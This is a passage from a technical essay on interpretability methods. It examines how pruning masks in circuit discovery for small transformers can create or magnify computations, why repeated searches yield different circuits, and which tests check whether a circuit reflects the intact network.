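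Deleting the circuit from the intact network may not reveal the problem either. If a third node C contributes $3x$, the intact network computes $D = 3x$ with a loss of 0.05. A mask that keeps only A still reaches a loss of 0.13. Deleting A from the intact network leaves B and C, so $D$ falls to $x$ and the loss rises to 0.31. A therefore looks both sufficient and necessary, although B cancels its contribution in the intact network. The task loss slightly favours C over A, but if C depends on three further nodes and A on none, the size penalty can easily make the search choose A.

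### Magnifying what is left

The second way to create a computation uses normalization, which strengthens a weak signal when a mask deletes the larger ones around it. Gao and colleagues use a version that divides the stream by its root mean square and doesn't subtract the mean:

$$\hat z_i = \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j z_j^2}} .$$

Suppose the stream has 1,024 channels, each with a value of about 1 or −1, so the root mean square is about 1. One channel carries a weak signal about the name, +0.5 for female and −0.5 for male, and the output layer adds this channel directly to the logit difference. The signal leaves normalization at 0.5 and gives the right pronoun 62%. Now a mask removes nearly everything and leaves 16 channels of size 1 plus the weak one. The root mean square falls to

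$$\sqrt{\frac{16 + 0.25}{1024}} \approx 0.126 ,$$

and the same 0.5 comes out as 4.0. The right pronoun gets 98%, and the loss drops from 0.47 to 0.02. The intact network barely used the signal, while the pruned network relies on it completely.

Magnification can also make a real mechanism look smaller than it is. Suppose 40 nodes each add 0.1 in favor of the right pronoun, for a total of 4. A circuit with only four of them adds 0.4, which would give the right pronoun a probability of 60%. If normalization multiplies this by eight, the total becomes 3.2 and the probability 96%. The four nodes do the same thing as in the intact network, but the circuit leaves out nine tenths of the mechanism.

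Mean ablation weakens this effect because the averages of the removed nodes stay in the stream. If half of the stream's squared size comes from averages, removing everything except the signal and these averages lowers the stream's root mean square only from 1 to 0.71. The signal then grows to 0.71 instead of 4, and the right pronoun gets a probability of 67%.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits after pruning, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. This step can magnify a signal too. Multiplying the logits by eight turns a difference of 0.5 into 4, much as normalization does in the example. They say it is unclear whether the step is principled in general. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some redundant nodes by hand, after checking that these were close to copies of nodes they kept, and scaled up two others to compensate. They warn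 that such rescaling, applied generally, can hide signals that are mixed together in one node.

### Drori's replication

Drori trained four transformers with two layers each on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights, and the three sparse ones had between 0.5 and 1.3 million non-zero weights. He used three tasks:

- continuing "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she", with five male and five female names;
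- a reduced version of the Mary and John task, in which "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him", the pronoun for the first name;
- ending a sentence with a question mark or a period.

His pruning followed Gao and colleagues closely, except that he set removed nodes to zero instead of their average.

The main result of the original study mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

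The circuits were also easy to interpret. In the circuit for the two-name task, an attention head reads nodes that respond to the gender of a name and attends most strongly to the start of the prompt, where the first name appears. Its output then suppresses "him" if that name is female. A model could plausibly solve the task this way, but Drori based this explanation on activations in the pruned model. When he compared pruned and intact models, he found four kinds of problem.

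Drori changed the pronoun task into a nonsense task, in which a male name should be followed by "is" and a female name by "when", as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05, which he estimates is over 95% accuracy. The circuit has about 30 nodes, while about 10 are enough for the real pronouns. It had to rank the correct word above every other word in the vocabulary, not just above the alternative.

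The model must represent the gender of names somewhere, since it can match "he" and "she" to them. The nonsense circuit probably uses that representation. But nothing in the training stories would teach a model to predict "is" after a man's name, so the step from gender to "is" must come from the mask. The circuit for the real task is a third of the size, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. Still, the nonsense circuit has only 30 nodes, few enough that a researcher could mistake it for a real mechanism if the task made sense.

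All the attention nodes in one pronoun circuit belong to a single head. In the original model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, it attends equally to every token because the mask removed all of its query and key nodes, so every score going into the softmax is zero. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over all the tokens carries the gender of the name.

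Mean ablation would probably have led to the same uniform attention. It gives every position the same average query and the same average key, so all the scores are equal. Uniform attention also weakens the signal, though normalization can make up the difference. In an eight-token prompt, the name contributes an eighth of its value, whereas the original head would pass on nearly all of it.

Pruning isn't always the cause of uniform attention in a circuit. The bracket-counting circuit also contains a head that averages over all tokens, but the unpruned model's failures on long lists suggest that the original head averages too. In Drori's example, by contrast, direct inspection showed that the original head's attention was not uniform.

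**Nodes with new roles.** Drori shows three nodes whose activations changed after pruning. The first is negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Pruning may have shifted the node's activation rather than reversed its role. If the node is near zero for the other gender in each model, pruning lowered its activation by a similar amount for all names, and it is still higher for male names than for female names. A layer that reads the node still receives this difference.

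The second and third examples can't be explained this way. In the pruned model, the second node's activation at the last token depends on the gender of the first name, and the node suppresses "him" accordingly. In the original model, its activation at that token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't be suppressing "him" based on gender. The third node detects questions in the pruned model, where its activation is negative on questions and near zero elsewhere. In the original model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

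For the two-name task, Drori learned masks only from prompts in which the two names have different genders. Two rules give the same answers on these prompts. The correct rule is to use the pronoun for the first name, and the wrong rule is to use the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. The rules give different answers only when the names have the same gender.

| Prompt | Right answer | Pronoun for first name | Opposite of second name |
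|---|---|---|---|
| leo …, mia urged | him | him | him |
| rita …, alex urged | her | her | her |
| leo …, alex urged | him | him | her |
| rita …, mia urged | her | her | him |

For the main test, Drori used the sparse model with 3,072 channels, which was right on 89% of prompts with different genders and 81% of prompts with the same gender. He pruned it 100 times, changing the mask's random starting values and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. They had learned the second rule, while the original model mostly follows the first. Drori was also worried that searches differing only in their random seed gave circuits with opposite behaviour on the new prompts.

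Drori concludes that the original model must have been using the first rule. It may have been using a little of both. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be +1 for a male and −1 for a female name, and suppose the model's preference for "him" over "her" is

$$D = a\,g_1 - b\,g_2 .$$

This equals $(a+b)\,g_1$ when the genders differ and $(a-b)\,g_1$ when they are the same. If we treat 89% and 81% as the model's probabilities on a typical prompt, they give differences of 2.09 and 1.45, so $a \approx 1.77$ and $b \approx 0.32$. The second rule would then be a weak side effect in the intact model. A mask that removed the first term and magnified the second six times would reach a loss of about 0.14 on the training prompts and pass Drori's filter. If it magnified the second term twelve times instead, the right pronoun would get a probability of only 2% on same-gender prompts. This account is a guess based on two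 averages, and the drop from 89% to 81% may have another cause. But it shows how normalization could make a minor tendency of the network look like a complete explanation of its behavior.

In a footnote, Drori reports ablating each node of the intact model, ranking the nodes by how much the loss rose, and counting how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. All the circuits he looked at did poorly. He doesn't put much weight on this, because the missing nodes were often active on nearly all inputs in no recognizable pattern, and may just keep the activations in their normal range, as a constant would. Gao and colleagues' deletion test measures whether the nodes in the circuit matter to the model, so a circuit can pass it and still leave out most of the nodes that matter.

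### Freezing the normalization

Drori measured how much magnification contributed. He confirmed that the stream just before the final normalization is smaller in the pruned model, so the normalization scales it up more. He then pruned again with the scales frozen. For each batch, he ran the intact model, stored the number by which each normalization divides, and used those numbers in the masked model. This keeps a weak signal weak no matter how much the mask removes.

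When the normalization scales were frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so much of the original circuits' small size came from normalization. This result doesn't show whether the mask had magnified unused signals or had magnified only a few of the nodes in a real mechanism, because freezing makes both kinds of circuit grow.

Freezing the scales had a mixed effect on the wrong rule. In the model with 3,072 channels, circuits found with frozen scales did better on same-gender prompts than circuits from ordinary pruning. In the model with 1,024 channels they did worse, which surprised Drori. He suggests the search settings may be the cause. He tuned them once for each model and task, then reused them in all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice could affect every run. He still thinks freezing is right, but he doesn't think it solves the problem.

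One would expect a mixed outcome if pruning creates computations in several ways. In the cancellation example, deleting node B leaves $D = 2x$ whether or not the scales are frozen. Freezing also doesn't restore an attention pattern after the mask has removed the queries and keys. The commenter who raised the cancellation problem proposed choosing the ablations of the removed nodes at random or adversarially instead, and argued that this would make freezing unnecessary.

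*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) uses a similar safeguard to study image classifiers. Each normalization in the masked model divides by its own scale or the intact model's scale, whichever is larger, so the mask can't make normalization amplify the remaining signal more than it does in the intact model. Zhang also trained the masks to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. Without the limit on normalization, circuits lost different amounts of fidelity in different models, and those of weight-sparse models looked smaller than they should have.

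This matters for the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues found between a sparse model and a dense one, because they did not freeze the scales in either. If normalization magnifies leftover signals more in one kind of model than in the other, part of the difference comes from the pruning method. Drori lists this as an open question. He would like someone to fix the pruning method and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

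Zhang studied a different kind of sparse model and did not find smaller circuits. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer after training, then trained the remaining weights further to recover accuracy. Circuits for recognizing a single class of image took up 15% of the dense model's nodes on average, and between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more in four sparse versions. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because training with few weights from the start may organize a network differently from deleting weights afterwards. It does show that having fewer weights isn't enough to make circuits smaller.

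### Zero or average

Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. A commenter was surprised, writing that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". The wording suggests that the commenter was on Gao and colleagues' team, which used nearly the same method. The same commenter called Drori's evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning "very crisp".

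The two derivations suggest why zero ablation could make circuits either larger or smaller. Setting a node to zero removes any constant that later nodes rely on, so the mask may have to keep extra nodes to replace it. But zero ablation also shrinks the stream further, which magnifies what is left and makes circuits smaller. Which effect is stronger may depend on the size of the constants in a particular model. Drori's models and Gao and colleagues' models differ in depth, training text and exactly where they limit the activations.

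Mean ablation can be similar to zero ablation, depending on the text used to compute the mean. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for finding everything a model needs for a task, and mean ablation for finding only the part that picks the right name, given that some name must come next. In a discussion of their work, they agreed that the advice about mean ablation applies to averages over the task's own prompts, and that averages over general web text should work just as well as zeros for finding everything the model needs. Gao and colleagues average over general training text, so the removed nodes give their circuits little information about the task, as with zero ablation, but the residual stream keeps more of its usual size.

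Gao and colleagues also explain why they didn't use interchange ablation. In the task about sets and strings, the two prompts in each pair share a variable name, but the name varies between pairs. Swapping activations within a pair leaves the name unchanged, so the resulting circuit can omit the step that copies the name to the end of the text, even though the model needs that step. In their early experiments, interchange ablation made good scores much easier to reach but produced unsatisfying circuits.

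Drori switched to zero ablation because it improved the trade-off between circuit size and loss, but his main advice is not to judge methods by that trade-off alone. He now thinks mean ablation might have given him more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name, many more than he had hoped for. Li and Janson's trained replacement values also improve the trade-off between size and loss, but that alone doesn't show whether a circuit is closer to what the intact model does.

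Drori's results have limits. His models have two layers, while Gao and colleagues' usually have eight, and his tasks come from simple stories. He inspected the circuits of the model with 1,024 channels more carefully than those of the others, and he gives selected examples of changed nodes, not a count. He blames the pruning method, not the sparse models, and says his results are little evidence about whether training models with few weights is promising. His results also do not show that any circuit in the original study is wrong. The evidence from the intact model for the string and bracket circuits still stands, but Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand. The sixteenfold difference is an average over 20 tasks, and most of the circuits behind it lack such evidence.

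### Judging weights without a task

If pruning is the weak step, researchers could skip it. Gao and colleagues hoped that people would eventually be able to read a sparse model's circuits from its edges without using a task. They were optimistic that someone could trace the string-closing circuit this way, because its four main components have only 41 edges in the whole model, including the 9 that the circuit uses. The bracket-counting circuit would be much harder to trace, with 283 edges on its six main channels and another 1,217 on parts that they left out of their description.

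*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this approach to single weights. A language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, and the account has to hold on new text, as in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. The test covers the full range of training text, so a weight's role in one narrow task can't be mistaken for its general role. By this standard, between 17% and 35% of the non-zero weights in two sparse transformers were interpretable, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones.

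These figures support the idea that sparse training makes networks easier to understand, and they don't depend on a search for small circuits. But they provide little information about how weights work together. Even in the better sparse model, about two thirds of the weights have no explanation that passes the test, and explaining individual weights doesn't yet explain how the model closes a string.

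*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary trained transformer instead of training a sparse one. According to Zhang, it rewrites the transformer's weights as products of sparse factors and finds smaller circuits at the same fidelity. This avoids the enormous amount of compute needed to train sparse models, and the factors come from the weights of the model people use. But extracting a circuit still means deciding which factors to delete, and deleting factors can break up cancellations and shrink the stream just as deleting neurons can.

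## Different masks that pass the same test

Drori pruned one network repeatedly and got circuits that agreed on the training prompts but often disagreed on new ones, so they can't all describe the network correctly. Masks may differ and still reach the same score because the network has more than one mechanism for the task, because they keep different unnecessary edges around a single mechanism, or because each mask has created its own computation.

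### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually compare two circuits by intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} .$$

Suppose a network has ten edges, circuit A keeps edges 1 to 4 and circuit B keeps edges 3 to 6. They share two of the six edges that are in at least one circuit, so the IoU is 33%. Two random sets of four edges would share 1.6 on average, for an IoU of about 25%, so 33% is hardly evidence of more than chance overlap. In large networks, chance overlap is much smaller. If both circuits keep a share $p$ of the edges at random, about $p^2$ of the edges are in both and $2p-p^2$ are in at least one, so the IoU is about $p/(2-p)$. For circuits that keep 3% of the edges, as many do in GPT-2 small, the chance IoU is about 1.5%.

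Two circuits can have a low IoU even if they work the same way. For example, two circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, could contain 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Suppose both include the same 54 edges, which perform the whole task, and the rest are random padding. About 42 of the padding edges would overlap by chance, so the circuits would share 96 of the 2,351 edges in their union, an IoU of 4.1%.

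### Searching for circuits with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues wanted to test the assumption that a network performs each task by one mechanism, or nearly one. They call a circuit $\varepsilon$-faithful if its accuracy on the task is at most $\varepsilon$ below the full model's. A task has non-unique circuits if two different circuits are both $\varepsilon$-faithful, and strongly non-unique circuits if their IoU is also small.

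To find such pairs, they used the edge-only version of DiscoGP, the method that learns masks under zero ablation. After finding one circuit $R$, they searched again with an extra penalty on the edges of $R$:

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e) .$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the network, $l_e$ is the learned score of edge $e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that the mask keeps it. The usual sparsity penalty is the same for every edge, and the new term adds a second penalty for edges that an earlier circuit already uses. The optimizer will therefore reuse an edge only if the alternatives are worse by more than this second penalty.

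On the name task in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that share 96, the same numbers as in the imagined pair with a common core. Both picked the right name on every test prompt. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, for an IoU of 1.9%. The real circuits share twice as many, a difference of more than seven standard deviations, so the two searches agreed more than chance would explain, although Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% IoU as close to chance.

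They repeated the search on a Python documentation task and on grammar tests from the BLiMP collection, such as continuing "Margaret is describing" with "herself" instead of "himself". The table compares pairs of circuits from ordinary searches with different random seeds to pairs found with the overlap penalty. All figures are percentages.

| Task | IoU, different seeds | IoU, overlap penalty | Accuracy of the penalized pair |
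|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 18.5 | 4.1 | 100 and 100 |
| BLiMP | 26.4 | 5.1 | 96.8 and 92.6 |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 21.0 | 6.2 | 96.0 and 95.3 |
| Python documentation | 21.3 | 11.0 | 98.9 and 100 |

Even without the penalty, a typical pair of circuits has an IoU of 20%, meaning four fifths of their combined edges belong to only one circuit. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who ran the search twice might take that IoU as a sign that the method is stable, because it is well above chance. The penalty lowers the overlap by a factor of two to five, usually with little loss of accuracy.

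The two name circuits look more alike at the level of nodes, sharing 64% of their heads and layers. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components. But each circuit touches about 70% of all nodes, so two random sets of that size would have an IoU of 54%.

### Eleven edges that every search kept

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task. On the name task, the 20 circuits found with the overlap penalty shared 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of them (0.15%). In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the corresponding circuits shared 39 of 11,470 edges, though they were only about 80% accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that more searches do not lead to a common core.

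The ratio is a poor basis for that conclusion because each new run can shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, but never the reverse. The 20 circuits share 11 edges, far more than chance would predict, even though the penalty discouraged the optimizer from using those edges again. If each search had picked about 930 edges at random, the circuits would have covered some 14,300 edges in total, and the expected number in all 20 would be practically zero.

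The 11 edges also do most of the task on their own, picking the right name more than 90% of the time with everything else set to zero. The evidence therefore fits a small common core plus many extra edges at least as well as it fits 20 different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that the extra edges may be noise that does not contribute to the function.

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 edges for the smallest subset that still works and found the three-edge circuit mentioned earlier, which is right on 86.7% of prompts. Its edges run from the token embeddings to the MLP in the first layer, from there to the values of attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. When they barred the search from using any of these three edges, it found no circuit for the name task with an accuracy above 80%.

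The wiring suggests how such a small circuit can work. No edge reaches the queries or keys of head 10.7, so the head averages over the whole prompt, like the one in Drori's pronoun circuit. Wang and colleagues classified 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover Head, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. In a prompt that contains "John" twice and "Mary" once, an even average would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. In the intact model, however, the head attends mostly to "Mary" and so lowers the score of the right answer. If this explanation is right, the mask has turned a head that opposes the answer into one that produces it. But this is only an inference from the wiring, and it doesn't explain why removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%.

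Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is dispensable, because the full model tolerates the loss of any single edge. They also split the name task by the order of the names and found good circuits for each half that avoid all three edges. The split makes the task much easier, though. In one half, the answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second. A mask can solve either half by copying a name from a fixed place, without identifying which name occurs twice. Circuits for the two halves therefore don't show that the full task can be done without the core.

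### A proof by counting

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that circuits with little overlap but nearly the same logits must exist. They assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the logits on each prompt, that contributions add up, and that there is no normalization. A circuit's effect is then a subset sum, like those that let random weights imitate trained ones. They divide the possible sums into small boxes of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits share a box and so produce nearly the same logits. With enough circuits per box, some pair in a box will also have a low IoU.

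For prompts with $D$ numbers to match in total and circuits of $s$ edges, the number of boxes is at most

$$\Big(\Big\lceil \tfrac{2sB}{\delta}\Big\rceil + 1\Big)^{D},$$

where $B$ is the largest contribution of any edge. This grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP layer, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small. If $\delta$ is no larger than $B$, there are more circuits than boxes only when $D$ is about 21 or less. A task with hundreds of prompts is far beyond that, even if each prompt contributes a single number. Real prompts resemble each other, so matching one often means matching many, but the proof doesn't use this.

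The counting argument also shows only that two circuits in the same box agree with each other, not that either agrees with the full model. Agreement with the model depends on a separate assumption, that removing edges changes the logits only slightly. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect different circuits with the same outputs, but weak support for the claim that many of them match the model.

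### How the loss and the method change the answer

The choice of loss strongly affects how much circuits from different seeds agree. Chen and colleagues reran Edge Pruning with its original output-matching loss and with a task loss. On the name task, the least similar pair of circuits had an IoU of 34% with the output-matching loss and 6.4% with the task loss. The output-matching circuits all shared 226 edges, out of an average of about 500 per circuit, while the task-loss circuits all shared only 35, out of about 320.

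They read this as a sign that Edge Pruning only seems stable, because an output-matching loss makes the mask keep edges that maintain the model's whole output distribution and have little to do with the task. But a stricter loss also rules out more masks. Any circuit that ranks "Mary" above "John" satisfies a task loss, so some of the variety among task-loss circuits comes from how loose that loss is. The greater agreement among output-matching circuits doesn't prove that they are right, since searches with the same loss and the same ablation may also share errors.

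Methods that don't learn masks have the same problem to a different degree. When Chen and colleagues changed only the arbitrary order in which ACDC tries the heads of a layer, the circuits for the name task averaged 353 edges under interchange ablation, and 174 edges appeared in every run. Under zero ablation, the circuits averaged about 2,200 edges, and only 302 appeared in every run. EAP gave different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

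### When the score prefers the worse circuit

When a search can return many circuits, researchers usually choose the one with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how well this works on 14 tasks, each with a reference circuit. Four are tasks in pre-trained language models that other researchers had studied by hand, including the name task and "greater than". The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain a specified circuit.

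For each circuit, Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured agreement, which is how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. For "Greater than", they instead counted any sufficiently late year as right. The agreement measurement always used interchange ablation with other prompts, which they call resampling. The KL score misranks two circuits of equal size if the one with lower agreement gets the better score.

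Ranking by faithfulness produced errors even without a search. Geng and colleagues made variants of each reference circuit by replacing anywhere from one edge to 75% of its edges with others, using 30 random seeds for each number of swaps. When both measurements used resampling, ranking by faithfulness put 4 to 8% of the pairs of variants in the wrong order in the language models, compared with about half for random choice.

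They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, using new prompts each time and always finding a circuit the same size as the reference circuit. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which is the only one that learns a mask. The table gives the percentage of circuit pairs that faithfulness misranked, comparing only circuits from the same method and task. The column headings name the ablation used for the faithfulness score.

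| Method | Language models, resampling | Language models, mean | Language models, zero | InterpBench, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 |
| Edge-SP (learned mask) | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 |

In the language models, learned masks had the lowest misranking rate under resampling and mean ablation, but on InterpBench they had the highest rate under resampling. Under zero ablation, the score was little better than chance for the language-model circuits found by three methods, including Edge-SP.

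How much a misranking matters in practice varies a great deal. When faithfulness misranked two Edge-SP circuits for the language models under resampling, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the model about 2 percentage points less often than the other. With 100 test prompts, a gap that small could easily be noise, so some of these misrankings would probably disappear with more prompts. Under zero ablation the average gap was almost 12 points, which is hard to explain by noise. But there the score and the test use different ablations, so part of the disagreement is the known one between zero ablation and interchange ablation, and resampling isn't necessarily the better measure.

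"Worse" here means only that a circuit reproduces the model's answers less often, not that it is further from the known mechanism. In the InterpBench results, Edge-SP circuits agreed with the model more often, on average, than the reference circuit did on five of the ten tasks, and EAP-IG circuits did so on nine. So a circuit can agree with the model on new prompts more often than the correct mechanism does at equal size. The reference circuits may be at a disadvantage, because Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing edge of each reference node, whether it matters or not, while the searches could use the same number of edges better.

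Edge-SP also returned 30 different masks in 30 runs on every task, while ACDC returned as few as five. Some of this variety comes from the new prompts in each run.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The nodes in a circuit still depend on signals from outside it, and replacing those signals in an ablation can affect two circuits differently. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals at points that the circuits leave out, trying up to 50 sets of restored signals per pair. For 96 pairs, faithfulness ranked the better circuit higher with at least one of these sets, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can decide the ranking. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show whether rankings flip just as easily in the wrong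 direction.

### One mechanism in many circuits

Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models, using ACDC rather than learned masks. They ran the search three times per model on each of four groups of words, from rare to common, and on a mixed group. In the largest model, circuits from the same group had an IoU of 38.5% and circuits from different groups 36.6%, so changing the kind of word changed the circuit only slightly more than repeating the search did.

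In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five groups accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Edges found in only one group had zero accuracy by themselves. Adding them to the edges common to all groups helped almost as much on other groups' words as on their own group's words. A circuit from one run also did as well on another run's test data as that other run's own circuit, even when only 21% of the edges recurred in all three runs.

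To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or recall an answer memorized in training. In six models, direct deletions confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule had an IoU of 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This control makes the negative result on copying convincing, at least for differences between whole components. The tests did not cover specialization at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

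Test scores also depend on how strictly a study applies the mask. Many studies keep all outgoing edges of every node in a circuit, not only the edges that the search chose. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all groups by 85 percentage points. Circuits with very different edges will look equally good under such a lenient test because it restores most of what each one left out.

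Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variation to the method and part to the network. The method they studied, EAP-IG, multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a node's output. Suppose the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one has two steps. The output rises by 0.1 in the first, where the gradient is 10, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The effect is 0.1 times 10, or 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 5 by the total change of 1 and gets 5. Their variant, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step and gets 1. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. CEAP removes some noise from gradient scores, but learned masks have other sources of noise, such as the random draws during the search.

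Changing the wording of the prompts changed the circuits, and a better score did not remove this effect. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 single prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with large overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues also used different circuits for different templates. The overlap across templates rose with sparsity, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks. However, most of this evidence compares the structure of circuits, and Bayat Makou and colleagues' results show that circuits can look different and still be interchangeable. Running each template's circuit on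 the other templates would settle whether these circuits are interchangeable.

### Separating redundancy from freedom in the search

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three sources of variation: an unstable search, several minimal circuits in the same network, and redundancy in the network. They argue that only deleting several circuits together would give evidence specific to redundancy. Two circuits, A and B, that share some edges but also have edges of their own illustrate why. The table gives the expected results of four experiments if the network has two separate mechanisms, if it has one mechanism in the shared edges, and if the masks created both circuits.

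| Experiment | Two separate mechanisms | One mechanism in the shared edges | Both circuits created by masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the shared edges | Task fails | Task works | Task fails |
| Delete A's own edges from the intact network | Task works | Task works | Task works |
| Delete the own edges of both A and B | Task fails | Task works | Task works |
| Delete all of A, including the shared edges | Task works | Task fails | Task works |

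Deleting one circuit's own edges thus tells nothing, and deleting both sets together separates two real mechanisms from circuits that the masks created.

Chen and colleagues' results already supply the last row. When they deleted either of the two name circuits from GPT-2 small, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing. Yet deleting circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place. If B were a separate mechanism that the intact model runs alongside A, the model should still have picked the right name. This result counts against their claim that such circuits are present and active together in normal operation. It fits better with the two circuits sharing a few essential edges, which is consistent with the 11 edges that all 20 searches kept.

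Even this result is uncertain. Because of DiscoGP's completeness term, a circuit may include a few edges that the whole network needs. Setting more than a thousand edges to zero may also damage the network in ways unrelated to names. Deleting random sets of edges of the same size would measure the general damage. Running the overlap search on a nonsense task, like Drori's "is" and "when", would measure how much freedom the mask has to create circuits. If the search also found 20 accurate circuits with few edges in common there, we could learn little about the network from the variety of circuits for a real task.

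## Tests of whether a circuit belongs to the unmasked network

Repeated searches show how much freedom a mask has, but a researcher with a single circuit needs to find out whether the intact network carries out the computation that the circuit describes. Several tests help answer this by comparing the circuit with the intact network in ways that the search did not optimize. Each test still passes some circuits created by the mask.

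### Comparing activations

The simplest test is to run the same prompts through the masked and the intact network and compare the activation of every kept node and the attention pattern of every kept head. This takes two forward passes per batch. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori used it to find a node that detects questions only after pruning.

A kept node's activations need not match exactly before and after pruning, because ablation changes the node's inputs even in a circuit that the network really uses. Some harmless differences are therefore expected, such as the uniform shift that may explain the first of Drori's changed nodes. Correlation across prompts is unaffected by such a shift, but it is also unaffected by scale, so a node whose signal is eight times stronger after pruning can still have a correlation of 1. The ratio of the standard deviations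 before and after pruning measures the change in scale, so it is worth reporting alongside the correlation.

Passing this test shows that the kept nodes compute the same quantities with and without the mask, but not that the intact network uses them. In the cancellation described earlier, node A writes a signal about a name's gender and node B writes the opposite. A has the same activation in both runs, so a mask that keeps A and deletes B passes, although A's signal never affects the intact network's answer. The test also misses magnification by the final normalization, because that happens after the last kept node.

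### Ablating only some of the excluded parts

The usual faithfulness score is computed by ablating everything outside the circuit at once. If the circuit excludes 100 nodes, this tests only one of the $2^{100}$ networks made up of the circuit and some subset of those nodes. If the intact network uses the circuit as described, the behavior should survive in the other networks too.

Take the same two nodes, which add $2x$ and $-2x$ to the logit difference, where $x=\pm1$ is the gender of the name. The mask keeps A. Let $r$ be the share of B's output that stays on, so that

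$$D = 2x - 2rx = 2(1-r)\,x .$$

| Share of B left on | Logit difference for $x=1$ | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full ablation) | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 1 (intact) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

Full ablation tests only the top row, where the circuit looks good. The loss averages 0.35 over random values of $r$, and an adversary that maximizes the loss picks $r=1$.

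The adversary can always choose the intact network (the bottom row), so a circuit's worst-case task loss can never be lower than the intact network's own loss. This rules out every circuit for Drori's nonsense task and every circuit in an untrained network, without an optimizer. It also makes a circuit that outscores its network suspicious. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports this on a grammatical agreement task, where median accuracy was 77.7% for the circuits and 76.4% for the original model, and suggests that interchange ablation had removed distracting pathways.

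If the network does perform the task, the intermediate ablations matter. The commenter who proposed adversarial ablation under Drori's post wanted an adversary to decide how much of each excluded part stays on. For a circuit $K$, $n$ excluded parts and a batch of $B$ prompts, the objective is

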